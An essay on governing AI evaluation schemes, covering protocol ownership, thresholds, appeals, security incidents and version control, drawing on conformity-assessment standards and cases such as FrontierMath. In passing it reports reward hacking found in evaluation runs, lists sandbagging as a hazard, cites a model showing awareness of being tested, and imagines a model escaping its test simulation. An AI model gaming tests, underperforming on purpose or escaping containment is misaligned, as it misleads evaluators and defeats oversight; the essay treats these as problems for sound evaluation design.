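# Governance functions in AI evaluation schemes: who owns protocols, sets thresholds, hears complaints, handles security incidents and controls versions

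## What an evaluation scheme is, who takes part, and why it needs these five functions

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model or system, or a review of its developer's practices, that yields a reported result. Most commonly, a tester gives a model a series of questions or tasks and scores its responses. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model can break into a computer network. Others look for unwanted behaviour such as lying, and some examine the developer's safety procedures. Developers run many of these tests in-house, and some also bring in outside organisations. At the end of September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. But according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an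 AI model is safe*, there are no common standards for how evaluators work with the companies or what their reports contain.

A lack of formal governance does little harm while the developer is the only reader of an evaluation's results. It becomes a problem when a regulator, a large customer and a foreign government all act on the same score. Somebody then has to own the protocol, the written procedure that sets the evaluation's tasks, environment, number of runs, scoring rule and reporting rule. Somebody also has to decide what a score means, hear objections, deal with leaks and break-outs, and record which version of the model was tested on which version of the test. These are governance functions, meaning recurring decisions or duties that need a named holder. A function is separate from the body that holds it, and one institution may hold several.

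### One evaluation and a scheme

Suppose a developer hires a security firm to try a new model on a hacking task. The two agree by phone on the task and the number of attempts. If the firm changes the time limit halfway through, it tells the developer, who takes the change into account when reading the result. A regulator who reads the report a year later doesn't know what the two agreed by phone, and neither does a second firm that wants to run the same test on a rival's model.

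The field of conformity assessment deals with this problem for medical devices, building materials and much else. Conformity assessment means demonstrating that an object fulfils stated requirements. Its vocabulary comes from two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, which published the current edition, *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles*, in 2020 and confirmed it in 2025. A companion text, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Fundamentals of and guidelines for conformity assessment schemes* (2025), applies that vocabulary to schemes. It is a draft and contains only recommendations. By June 2026 ISO/IEC had a final version in the approval phase.

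In this vocabulary, a scheme is a set of rules and procedures that describes the object of assessment, identifies the requirements and provides the methodology. ISO/IEC define the term so widely that a scheme exists whenever anyone performs conformity assessment, even if the parties agree on it orally and use it once, so the telephone call above could qualify. The association of European accreditation bodies, EA (2023), uses a narrower definition that requires the rules to be documented and publicly available. The narrower definition is the useful one when strangers rely on the results, so from here on "scheme" means the published rules on what an evaluator assesses, against which requirements, by which method, and who does the work.

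A good test is therefore only part of a scheme. ISO/IEC state that a method for a single activity, such as a test method or a sampling plan, is not by itself a methodology for showing that an object meets its requirements. Someone must still review the evidence and decide whether the object meets them.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) argue that a standardised assessment process gives outsiders consistent expectations, comparability between systems and practices that organisations can share. They concede that a one-off assessment may find much the same faults in an AI system. They tried their framework on two tools, one that tags business documents and one that allocates housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. Two dissimilar cases can't show how much a standard process improves comparability, so for now that part of the claim rests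 on reasoning. I think most readers of two incompatible test reports would find the reasoning sound, but nobody has measured the improvement.

### Who takes part

The scheme owner is the organisation responsible for developing and maintaining the scheme. ISO/IEC added "owner" to their vocabulary only in 2020. An owner need not run the scheme day to day, and it can be a public authority, a trade association, a non-profit or an evaluator. ISO/IEC recommend that the owner be a legal entity, use people competent in both the technical subject and conformity assessment, and hold insurance or reserves to cover its liabilities. European accreditors also require, among other things, that the owner have the authority to change the scheme's requirements.

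The evaluator carries out the evaluation. ISO/IEC call the evaluator a conformity assessment body, a term that covers both testing laboratories and firms that audit management. The developer is the company whose model, system or practices the evaluator examines. ISO/IEC call the developer the provider of the object.

Conformity assessment also sorts activities by the interests of whoever performs them. A developer's test of its own model is first-party, and a prospective buyer's test is second-party. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. An outside contractor that acts on the developer's behalf and under its control still counts as first-party, so an external name on the report does little to show that the test was independent. ISO/IEC list regulators among the organisations that can represent users' interests, so a regulator that does its own testing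 of a model would be a second party.

An accreditation body attests that an evaluator is competent, impartial and consistent in a stated kind of assessment. Its authority can come from government, contracts, market acceptance or scheme owners. In Europe it comes from government, as Kuch and Kirmes explain in *AI Certification*. Both work for the German accreditation body, DAkkS.

An oversight body inspects evaluators after they are admitted and can discipline them. The ISO/IEC draft does not define a separate party for this role. Accreditation bodies do part of the oversight body's work, since they can suspend or withdraw an accreditation. Another part resembles what ISO/IEC call scheme integrity, in which someone repeats a selection of the evaluators' work or checks it in detail, so that evaluators have a reason to be careful. A regulator is a public authority that applies the law to developers.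 It may own a scheme, or it may only act on results that others produce.

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations, arranges the rules for these parties in five levels:

| Level | What it contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements for accreditation bodies |
| 2 | Activities for which evaluators seek accreditation, such as testing or inspection |
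| 3 | The general standard for each activity |
| 4 | Further rules for a particular product or sector, including certification schemes |
| 5 | Requirements for the assessed object |

The upper part of this table is fairly well developed for AI. Kuch and Kirmes argue that the general standards are sufficient, even for complex models, and that the gaps are in specific schemes, agreed test methods and thresholds. They could not point to any accepted level at which a model counts as "robust" or a dataset as too biased.

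### Testing, auditing, certification and accreditation

Testing means determining one or more characteristics of an object by following a procedure, according to *Testing*, a lexicon entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that uses the ISO/IEC wording. "Two completions in ten runs" is a complete test result, even though it doesn't include a judgment about whether two is too many.

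Auditing means examining a subject against a set of criteria. In conformity assessment, the subject is typically an organisation's management system. Kuch and Kirmes apply audits to the company that provides or uses the AI, and testing to its datasets, models, software and hardware. Writers on AI use the term less consistently. Kim and colleagues use "audit" only for checking a system's outputs, mostly after deployment, and "assurance" when the examination also covers how people built and ran the system. They acknowledge that other authors call all of this auditing. Readers can therefore learn little from the word "audit" in a company's pledge unless the company also says what the auditor will examine.

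Certification is a third party's statement, based on a decision, that an object fulfils the requirements. When a developer makes such a statement about its own product, it is called a declaration. Kuch and Kirmes write that only an accredited body may certify, but the ISO/IEC definition requires only that the certifier be a third party.

Accreditation is a third party's statement that an evaluator, such as a laboratory, has shown it can perform a certain kind of test properly. It is not evidence about whether any particular model is safe.

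### An invented example

In a hypothetical scheme, a standards institute owns a test in which an AI model attacks a simulated company network. A run counts as a completion if the model gets from an outside machine to a protected database. A private evaluator runs the test ten times on each model and reports the share of runs that end in completion. An accreditation body has approved this evaluator for this kind of test. A regulator does no testing itself, but requires a model's developer to add safeguards if the reported rate is 20% or more.

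Suppose the scheme's documents contain only that. The evaluator tests a new model, which completes the attack in two of the ten runs.

### The life of one result

The written test protocol gives the number of runs but no time limit for each. It also doesn't specify whether the model may start again after a failed attempt, or which harness to use (the software around the model, meaning tools, prompts, memory and context management). Under the ISO/IEC guidelines, the body that performs the work decides whatever the rules leave open. The evaluator here might allow two hours per run, while a second accredited evaluator might allow eight and see four completions from the same model. Both would have followed the rules, and accreditation would not expose the discrepancy because both are competent. However, ISO/IEC warn that very detailed rules can make a scheme narrow and delay improvements to it.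 A protocol therefore needs an owner to decide how much detail to include, give binding answers to evaluators' questions and revise the text later. Without one, each evaluator continues to set its own time limit.

Next, someone has to say what the score means. Two in ten is 20%, so the model appears to have reached the threshold, the level at which a stated consequence follows. But ten runs are few. A model whose true completion rate is exactly 20% would show one completion or none in about 38% of such tests, and its developer would then add no safeguards. Is that an acceptable rate of error? Should the scheme demand more runs, or a lower line? Skill at attacking networks does not answer these questions. They call for a decision rule, which turns an uncertain measurement into "crossed" or "not crossed", and for a determination, the formal finding by a named body that the threshold has or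 has not been crossed. (ISO/IEC use "determination" differently, for the gathering of evidence, and call the finding a "decision".)

Conformity assessment allows schemes that make no such finding. ISO/IEC give the example of a building material that a laboratory tests for strength and weather resistance under a scheme that doesn't provide for a decision. Anyone may then use the results for any purpose. This may suit buyers of building materials who know what strength they need. In the AI example, the regulator could treat two completions as crossing the threshold, the developer could dismiss them as noise, and an authority abroad could apply its own threshold. A scheme that names no body to decide these matters leaves open who may set or change the 20% threshold, who chooses the decision rule, and whose finding binds the developer.

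The developer then objects because it found in the logs that one of the two completions relied on a fault in the simulated network, a password that the institute's programmers had left in an open file. Excluding that run lowers the rate to one in nine, or 11%, and counting it as a failure lowers it to one in ten. Either way, the developer does not have to provide safeguards.

In conformity assessment, an appeal is a request by the assessed party that a body reconsider a decision about it. A complaint is any other expression of dissatisfaction with a body's work to which the sender expects a response. The developer can therefore appeal against a finding that its model crossed the threshold, while a rival or a member of the public who suspects that the score is too low can only complain. ISO/IEC recommend that both go first to the body concerned and reach the scheme owner only if that body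 has not resolved them or cannot. In the example, the developer would appeal first to the evaluator, which would judge its own scoring, and then to the institute, which would judge its own faulty network. An employee of the evaluator who saw a manager drop an unfavourable run would have to complain first to their employer. If the scheme names nobody to hear appeals and complaints, the regulator cannot tell whether 20% is final, or whether the duty to add safeguards applies during the dispute.

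A security incident is a loss of confidentiality, integrity or containment connected with an evaluation. For example, a contractor might post the layout of the simulated network online with a worked solution, or the model might escape the simulation during a run and reach a real company's computer. Older conformity assessment offers less guidance on security incidents than on the other functions. ISO/IEC recommend that the owner protect confidential information, and they mention cyberattacks, along with pandemics, among the sudden changes for which a scheme can prepare. Neither passage covers tested objects that cause damage by acting on their own, a risk that seldom arises with products such as building materials.

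The example doesn't settle who can order every evaluator, including those at other firms, to stop using the task, or who calls the company whose computer the model reached. Both questions are urgent, and the evaluator and the developer may each assume that the other has made the call. Later, somebody has to decide whether scores from before the leak are still valid and whether scores from after it are worth anything.

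Last, the test or the model changes. The institute repairs the open password file and issues a new edition of the network. Three weeks later, the developer updates the model but keeps the product name. The regulator's file now contains a score for an old model on an old test. ISO/IEC say that a scheme's rules can include how far an object may change before it needs a new assessment. They also recommend that scheme owners have a process for changing the scheme itself, with transition periods where necessary. In one of the simplest kinds of product certification, the certificate covers the type that the laboratory examined, and the certifier attests nothing about items produced later. If this rule were applied strictly to AI, every update would void the model's score, while a loose reading would let the score still apply after the model had gained considerable new abilities.

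Version control determines where to draw the line between these readings and who keeps the record. Keeping the record is hard because the evaluator knows which model it ran, the developer knows what has changed in the model, and the institute knows what has changed in the test. Unless someone is responsible for combining their records, no one can tell whether the figure in the regulator's file is still valid.

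### Whether five is the right number

The five functions are separate jobs, even if one body does them all. One could argue for fewer, since the ISO/IEC guidelines place much of this work with the scheme owner, who is to manage changes, protect confidential information and receive complaints that others could not resolve. An owner with enough staff and money might take on all five. But setting a threshold requires a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, which skill in test design does not supply. An escape needs a response within hours, while a protocol revision can take months. Complaints will sometimes concern the owner. If a scheme assigns "governance" to one body without listing the jobs, any gaps may well go unnoticed until the missing jobs need doing.

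One could also argue for more than five functions, since evaluators need approval, access to the model and money, and someone has to publish the results. A fair way to sort these is to ask whether each needs its own recurring decision or is a condition on which the other decisions depend.

The evaluator's access to the model is one of the conditions of a test. SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its public release. It narrowed the scope of its work and, NPR reports, received only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. In the invented scheme, too little time might limit the test to six runs. One completion would then give 17%, below the 20% line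 for safeguards, and two would give 33%, so a single run could decide whether safeguards were required. The protocol's owner can set a minimum level of access and declare results obtained with less invalid, but making a developer comply takes power from outside the test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the NPR report, says that the companies hold all the bargaining power, and he wants legal mandates for third-party evaluation.

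Funding is also a condition, and it affects every function. ISO/IEC suggest that the interested parties agree on the funding model before anyone drafts the content of a scheme. Funding can take forms other than fees. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, takes no payment from AI companies for its work except access to their products at less than the full cost of computing. But it has disclosed that this access, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. An evaluator in that position can still count completions honestly, though it is a poor choice to rule on an appeal from the company that supplies the access.

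Publication is mostly part of the protocol, which includes a reporting rule that sets what the evaluator must disclose and to whom. However, withholding details after a leak is part of incident handling, and marking an old score as out of date is part of version control. Publication would need its own decision-maker if developers could veto individual reports, but the reporting rule can avoid this by giving them no veto.

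Approving evaluators is the strongest candidate for a sixth function. It recurs, because accreditation runs in cycles and a body can suspend or withdraw it. It also requires judgement, and none of the five functions includes it. It is left out for two reasons. First, it concerns the evaluator and comes before any result exists, whereas the five functions arise over the life of a result. Second, conformity assessment already assigns it to accreditation bodies, which have an international standard for their work. For AI evaluators, however, accreditation still lacks the specific schemes and agreed methods that Kuch and Kirmes found missing. It needs them because an accreditation body can attest to competence in a test only after someone has settled what the test is.

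## Who owns the evaluation protocol

Someone has to manage an evaluation protocol after it is written, because evaluators run into cases the text doesn't cover, models become too capable for the tasks, and some tasks have to stay secret. For a scheme's purposes, whoever handles these problems owns the protocol. Owning it involves much more than holding the copyright. Ownership consists of four rights, and a scheme can give each to a different body.

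Owning an evaluation protocol includes four rights. The first is the right to change the protocol, for example by adding a two-hour limit to each run of a hypothetical hacking test. The second is the right to interpret it in doubtful cases, such as whether a run counts as a completion if the model reaches the protected database but crashes it before reading anything. The third is the right to hold the secret test items, here the layout of the simulated network and a worked solution, and to decide who may see them and when. The fourth is the right to license the test, which means deciding who may run it and publish scores under its name.

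The institute in the example could keep all four rights, or it could let a panel of security researchers answer the evaluators' questions and have a government laboratory store the network's layout. Either arrangement can work if the scheme's documents name the holder of each right. If they don't, each right tends to fall to whoever is best placed to use it, often the developer or the evaluator.

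### What European accreditors require of an owner

Before a national accreditation body in Europe approves evaluators for a voluntary scheme, it has to check the scheme and its owner against EA's document EA-1/22. EA designed the document for owners that have contracts with their evaluators. It doesn't apply to a scheme that one evaluator wrote for its own use.

The owner must be a legal entity, or a defined part of one, that is legally responsible for its activities. It must show that the market needs the scheme, and EA gives particular weight to the views of those who will use the results. A regulator's need for a test can also be evidence, so the institute in the example would have little trouble meeting this requirement. The owner also has to pay for the accreditation body's review.

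Under EA's rules, the owner may let only accredited evaluators use the scheme, and each must sign an agreement to use it as it is, "without any limitations and without any additions". The owner must also commit to accepting results from evaluators that any recognised European accreditation body has approved for the work, which leaves it little room to license only the evaluators it prefers.

Interpretation of the protocol gets less attention. EA wants owners to word requirements so that everyone reads them the same way, with limiting values and tolerances where relevant. When accreditation bodies in several countries work with one scheme, they must send their questions to the owner through a single lead body, which should keep the owner from giving different answers in different countries. An AI scheme would need something similar for evaluators, ideally a public list of questions and binding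 answers.

Owners must tell evaluators and the lead accreditation body about proposed changes. For a scheme that runs in several countries, the owner lists every change, documents how it affects the original validation and, where necessary, sets transition deadlines. The other accreditation bodies then normally have at least 30 days to comment.

Thirty days is a long time to leave a password in an open file. EA asks for a completely new evaluation if the owner switches to another conformity assessment standard or makes new demands on accreditation bodies, but otherwise it handles a small repair much like a redesign. A scheme could avoid this delay by keeping the contents of the simulated network out of its text. The rules would then specify what kind of network evaluators must use and who may repair it, and the institute could remove the password the same day.

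National accreditation bodies can't be scheme owners. EA makes the owner entirely responsible for a scheme's technical robustness, while the accreditation body checks only that the owner's way of ensuring robustness was suitable and thorough. This separation makes sense because a body that owned a test would have a reason to overlook its flaws when approving others to run it. But it also means that an accreditation logo on a report isn't an endorsement of the test. If the hacking task measures hacking poorly, the institute is responsible, and perhaps nobody else has checked for that flaw.

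### What validation would demand of an AI test

EA requires validation, a documented demonstration that the scheme does what its owner claims. The owner describes the scheme's purpose, requirements and methods, and analyses whether the requirements suit the purpose and the methods suit the requirements. The scheme must also complete a trial. At a minimum, the trial should show that evaluators can carry out the assessment in practice, that the assessment measures the characteristic the owner means to measure, and that the results are reproducible. EA doesn't say how long the trial should last.

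Suppose the institute says that its hacking test identifies models that would give a criminal serious help in breaking into company networks. It must then argue that success on one simulated network indicates success on real ones. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to ensure that results mean much outside the specific settings of a test.

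*Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, gives guidance on building this argument. It advises evaluators to record whether a test measures the ability of interest directly, is only conceptually related to it, or predicts some later outcome. It also recommends a baseline, such as human performance. A model's 20% success rate at breaking into the simulated network looks modest if professional penetration testers succeed 90% of the time, but alarming if they succeed only 10% of the time.

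The institute would also need to show that a completion reflects skill. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists five hazards:

- **Reward hacking:** the model gets credit through a shortcut in the task or the scorer.
- **Refusals:** the model declines the task, which hides what it could have done.
- **Contamination:** the model saw the answers in training or can look them up during the test.
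- **Broken problems:** the task has a wrong answer key, missing files or an exposed solution.
- **Sandbagging:** the model deliberately does worse than it could.

The rules for disqualifying a run can change a result a great deal. When METR tested GPT-5.4, it first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found reward hacking among the successes, and excluding those runs lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. The disqualification rule therefore belongs in the protocol before testing starts, because an evaluator that writes it afterwards already knows which result the developer would prefer.

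Sandbagging is harder to validate against because a model, unlike concrete, may behave differently when it is being tested. Apollo, another evaluator, told GPT-5.5 in effect that high scores might lead to the removal of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that it was aware of being in an alignment evaluation, compared with none in the control condition. OpenAI reports both findings and treats the second as a reason for caution about the first, which seems right.

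Two equally competent evaluators can fail to reproduce each other's findings by chance, even with identical rules and equipment. If a model's true completion rate is exactly 20% and each evaluator runs it ten times, they will disagree about whether it reached the 20% line in about 47% of such pairs. Different findings from two laboratories on one model would therefore be almost no evidence of the protocol's quality. If the institute wanted to know whether an eight-hour limit gives higher scores than a two-hour limit, and the true rates were 40% and 20%, it would need roughly 80 runs under each limit to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

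The invented scheme also has only one network, so it can't use separate networks for tuning and final scoring. Evaluators usually have to adjust prompts and settings to get a model's best performance, a process known as elicitation. The International Network warns against doing this on the items that produce the final score, and calls it one of the most common and consequential errors in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, plus a handful for first experiments. With ten or so networks, the institute could set aside two or three for the final test and keep evaluators from seeing them beforehand.

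No owner could validate an AI test once and for all, because new models might complete every run by the end of a long trial, and the test would no longer distinguish between them. The people who validate the test probably have to stay on and repeat parts of the work, so it matters who employs them.

### A developer as owner

Developers know their own models best. In one example from the playbook, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 performed better on its simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction, which preserves relevant context as an interaction grows longer. An outside evaluator who didn't know this would get too low a score and might conclude that the model was safer than it is.

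OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim that an evaluation can support and recommends a different setup for each. To find out what a system can do at its best, evaluators should use the strongest credible harness and budget. To compare two systems, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either a shared harness or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could. The distinction is useful because a harness that allows a fair comparison can understate what either model could do with better tools.

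The token budget matters as much. OpenAI cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. If 59% were a relative gain and applied to the invented test, a model that completed 15% of its runs on the small budget would complete about 24% on the large one, so the same model would cross the regulator's threshold.

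Whoever chooses the harness and the budget has a good deal of power over the result. OpenAI asks evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, and gives them guidance on getting the best performance, though it doesn't claim to own other organisations' protocols. For tests of dangerous capabilities, this goes against the company's narrow interest, because better tools raise the score and a higher score can lead to restrictions.

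OpenAI suggests the open-source Codex CLI as one possible shared harness for coding agents. Anyone can inspect it, but because OpenAI develops it, it may well suit OpenAI's models better than a competitor's when the two are compared. The playbook reports no measurement of whether it does, and a protocol owner with no competing model would have to check.

A developer's control over access also gives its advice more influence. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, described how its members arrange third-party assessments "where appropriate". If the developer decides when an assessment is appropriate and who conducts it, an evaluator may find it hard to decline the developer's recommended setup. In a scheme, the developer could instead submit the same advice to the institute as a public proposal, which the institute could adopt, reject or ask to have tested.

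### Evaluators as owners

The AI Evaluator Forum brings together organisations that do evaluations. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, an invitation to the group's launch in San Diego, lists speakers from Transluce, METR, SecureBio, RAND and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, among others, and announces a forthcoming standard. That standard, AEF-1, sets conditions for independent work but doesn't prescribe a test, so the invented scheme could adopt it and would still need a hacking task.

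Evaluators are good at noticing which conditions ruin an evaluation, such as too few days with a model, because they have worked under those conditions. They also run the evaluations themselves, so they can revise their methods when tools change. METR, for instance, expanded its task suite and moved to new testing software for its time-horizon measurements, then announced the change and retested models under the new setup.

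They are in a worse position to write rules about their own conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. It also argues that AEF-1 requires disclosure when a competitor owns part of an evaluator but doesn't expressly prohibit competitor control, and that it can't deal with an evaluator's fear of losing access next time. Bak-Coleman illustrates the problem with an invented evaluator who receives a lucrative job offer from the company he is assessing.

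The example shows that the rules permit a bad case, but not that such cases occur. Rules for evaluators also can't easily remove the fear of losing future access, since the developer grants that access. The omissions about job offers and competitor control look easier to fix. The Forum has since taken a firmer line on part of this. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a September open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for embedded evaluation organisations that frontier AI companies neither own nor govern, and that have no other significant commercial business with them. However, the letter doesn't amend AEF-1, and it covers only embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with standing access.

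A members' standard is also hard to keep uniform. SecureBio follows principles that "expand upon" AEF-1, and EA's rule against additions would forbid this. Additions to minimum conditions do little harm, since an evaluator that discloses more than the minimum still meets it. But if SecureBio added an hour to each run of a hacking test, nobody could compare its scores with another evaluator's. The ban on additions therefore makes much more sense for the parts of a protocol that affect the score than for those that protect the evaluator's independence.

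Others have started to use AEF-1 beyond its intended scope. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applies it to twelve evaluation projects, including joint testing exercises and projects with African participation. The paper acknowledges that AEF-1 was meant for third-party evaluations of developers' systems and fits some of the cases imperfectly. Researchers can reasonably adapt the standard themselves, but a regulator that wanted to rely on it would need the Forum to say which deviations are acceptable.

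### A company as owner

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents, systems that take actions as well as produce text. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched it in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. An auditor examines the vendor's evidence once a year, and AIUC runs technical tests every quarter between audits.

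The quarterly tests are an advantage for products that change this often. A company can also act on a customer's complaint without waiting for a committee. BSI, the British standards and certification firm, now audits vendors' operational controls for AIUC-1, so at least one large firm uses the standard besides Schellman, the first auditor AIUC accredited.

AIUC keeps the right to license auditors to work under AIUC-1. EA's ban on accreditation bodies as owners applies to national bodies and not to a private company, but the reasoning behind the ban applies to both. BSI advertises accreditation by three national bodies for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, and a buyer could easily assume that this accreditation also covers AIUC-1. AIUC also tests, certifies and sells insurance, which raises a larger question about combining functions.

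By contrast, AIUC only partly controls how its standard is interpreted. Zeltser points out that the standard does not define an AI agent, so vendors can decide what counts as one. They also choose which product to submit and which tools and data the audit will cover. The invented scheme would have the same problem if it tested "the model" and let the developer choose among several versions, some with stronger safeguards. EA asks owners to state the object of assessment as specifically as possible. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the auditor covered. Without that information, a certificate may have little to do with the product on sale.

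### A public network as owner

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Governments founded it in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and later changed its name and focus. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the July document as the Network's first best-practice guidance and expects that agreement among the institutes will make evaluations more comparable.

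The concrete advice is that evaluators should label versions of a test so that readers can trace each score to the version that produced it. They should also keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and check automated graders against human judgement on a sample. They should begin with small runs, because finding a mistake in the setup takes fewer resources that way.

The document, however, covers only automated evaluations that others have already built. It excludes building new evaluations, interpreting results, testing safeguards and studying how much a model helps people do harm. It also excludes tests of AI agents, although the Network says that many of the practices apply to them. For the invented hacking test, the document would therefore provide useful general advice on logging and statistics, but no agreed rule on time limits or harnesses.

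The document is also guidance with no owner in EA's sense. Its sections run from choosing objectives to debugging, and none sets out a procedure for revising the text or answering questions about it. To own a scheme under EA's rules, the Network would have to be a legal entity or leave ownership to one. One member could own the scheme, but the other nine governments would then rely on a foreign agency.

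### FrontierMath and the right to secret items

A dispute over mathematics problems showed how much the right to hold secret items matters. In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems with answers that a computer can check. Mathematicians wrote the problems for the collection, and Epoch kept nearly all of them private so that models wouldn't encounter them in training. The best models at the time solved less than 2%.

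OpenAI had paid for the work, but Epoch didn't mention this in the first version of its paper. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support around the same day, in a revised version.

Many readers learned of Epoch's partnership with OpenAI only in January 2025, when a post on the forum LessWrong complained that contributing mathematicians hadn't known about it. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have pushed harder for openness. He also wrote that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Later that month, Epoch said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them.

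Epoch promised more openness about funding and access, and began completing a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. In April 2025 it reported that the publicly released o3 had solved about 10% of the problems in Epoch's own tests, well below OpenAI's figure. The released model differed from the one in the December announcement, and OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more computing time and a different selection of problems, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the problems.

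Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise. The harm was that outsiders couldn't rule out a breach and, for several weeks, didn't know that one was possible. Epoch wrote the benchmark and could revise it, as it later did to correct errors, but a company whose models were tested on it had most of the answers. The equivalent in the invented scheme would be a developer paying for the simulated network and receiving its layout, with the regulator finding out only after reading the score.

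Developer funding doesn't have to lead to this. Hard problems are expensive, and a developer may be the only party willing to pay for them. But the contract should leave the secret items with the owner, and the owner should publish who has seen them, including its funders. A holdout set is a weaker remedy because it protects only the items in it. It is still far better than a verbal promise, since a much lower score on the unseen problems suggests that the model's score on the others is inflated.

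### Which details to publish

EA requires a scheme's rules to be public, but on a natural reading the owner can still keep test items secret. The owner can publish how the test works without publishing the questions, as examination boards do every year. The difficulty is deciding which details count as rules.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers' reports would state clearly what the evaluations test, how evaluators conducted them and how the results informed decisions. OpenAI's similar list for agents includes the claim, the tested system, the harness, the budget and the validity checks, all subject to security and confidentiality limits. If the developer alone decides when those limits apply, it could withhold most of the items on the list.

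Government evaluators haven't settled what to share either. After a meeting of the Network, UK AISI listed this among the questions still open. Explaining methods helps others check them but may also help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. The institute notes that this conflict is likely milder for harmless capabilities.

A workable way to decide whether to publish a detail is to ask whether readers need it to understand the score, and whether it would help a model pass or an attacker succeed. The number of runs, the time limit, the token budget, the scoring rule and the version of the test should be public, because readers need them and publishing them does little damage. The same goes for the list of people and companies with access to the secret items. Current tasks and their solutions should stay secret, as should any working method for getting around a model's safeguards.

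Full logs fall in between. They often contain the tasks, but the developer in the example found the open password file in them, and keeping them from everyone would have hidden that fault. The owner could show the logs in confidence to the developer, a second evaluator and the regulator, and publish a description of what they contain. The developer would then know the task, so the institute might have to retire that network and budget for a new one.

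The owner can publish retired tasks so that outsiders can judge their quality. This works for mathematics, but a retired task about growing a pathogen is as dangerous as a current one, so the owner would have to rely on a few outside experts to check it.

### Should the owner be public or specialist?

The main argument for a public owner is neutrality. In the example, a score of 20% costs the developer money and a score of 10% may leave the public less safe, so both sides need to believe that whoever wrote the test had nothing to gain from either result. OpenAI competes in the tests it advises on, the Forum's members depend on developers for access, and AIUC sells the certificate. A public body can avoid these particular conflicts of interest.

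Governments have their own interests, though. In February 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, announced that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions (NIST, 2026). A Chinese or French developer might not regard that as neutral. This objection is weaker against a public body that follows a published scoring rule, because national interest is more likely to influence which risks a government tests for than whether a particular run counts as a completion. The objection is stronger if the same body can change the rule without consulting anyone abroad.

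Those who prefer specialists argue that they work faster. The Network published its first guidance twenty months after it was founded, while the Forum released its standard at its own launch. Drafting the guidance took less time than that, since members were discussing best practices for automated evaluations in San Diego in December 2025, about seven months before publication. But seven months is still a long time in this field, and the guidance leaves most of the difficult kinds of test for later.

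A quick first edition doesn't guarantee quick revisions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) still cites AEF-1 as version 1, with an update in December 2025. But every change to the tasks or the harness makes it harder to compare new scores with old ones, so an AI scheme needs a fast way to repair faults and a slower one for changing what the test measures. A public owner could have both if it delegated the repairs.

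Secrecy depends more on the contract terms and who has access than on whether the owner is public, so this other argument for specialists is weaker than it seems. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* offers developers voluntary tests of their models on unseen data, in a sequestered environment meant to prevent contamination, so a public body can keep test items secret. FrontierMath had a specialist owner, but its funder could read most of the answers.

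Technical skill is harder to replace. Few public bodies could build a convincing simulated network, notice that a model had found a shortcut and fix the flaw before the next evaluation. This is a good reason to involve specialists, but they don't need all four rights. It would probably be better for a public body to approve changes to what the test measures and license evaluators on equal terms, and for a specialist with no model of its own to build the tasks, repair them and keep them secret under contract. The specialist could also answer evaluators' questions, provided that it publishes the answers and the public body can overrule them.

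Under this division, a public body that can't judge a proposed change will tend to approve whatever the specialist sends it, so the specialist owns the protocol in practice. To prevent this, the public body would need at least a few people who can run the test themselves, and enough money to ask a second specialist when they have doubts.

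## Who decides thresholds, and what follows when one is crossed

Even a well-run protocol only produces a score. In the invented scheme, four decisions determine how that score affects the developer: setting the 20% threshold, choosing the decision rule, judging whether the threshold has been crossed, and imposing the duty to add safeguards.

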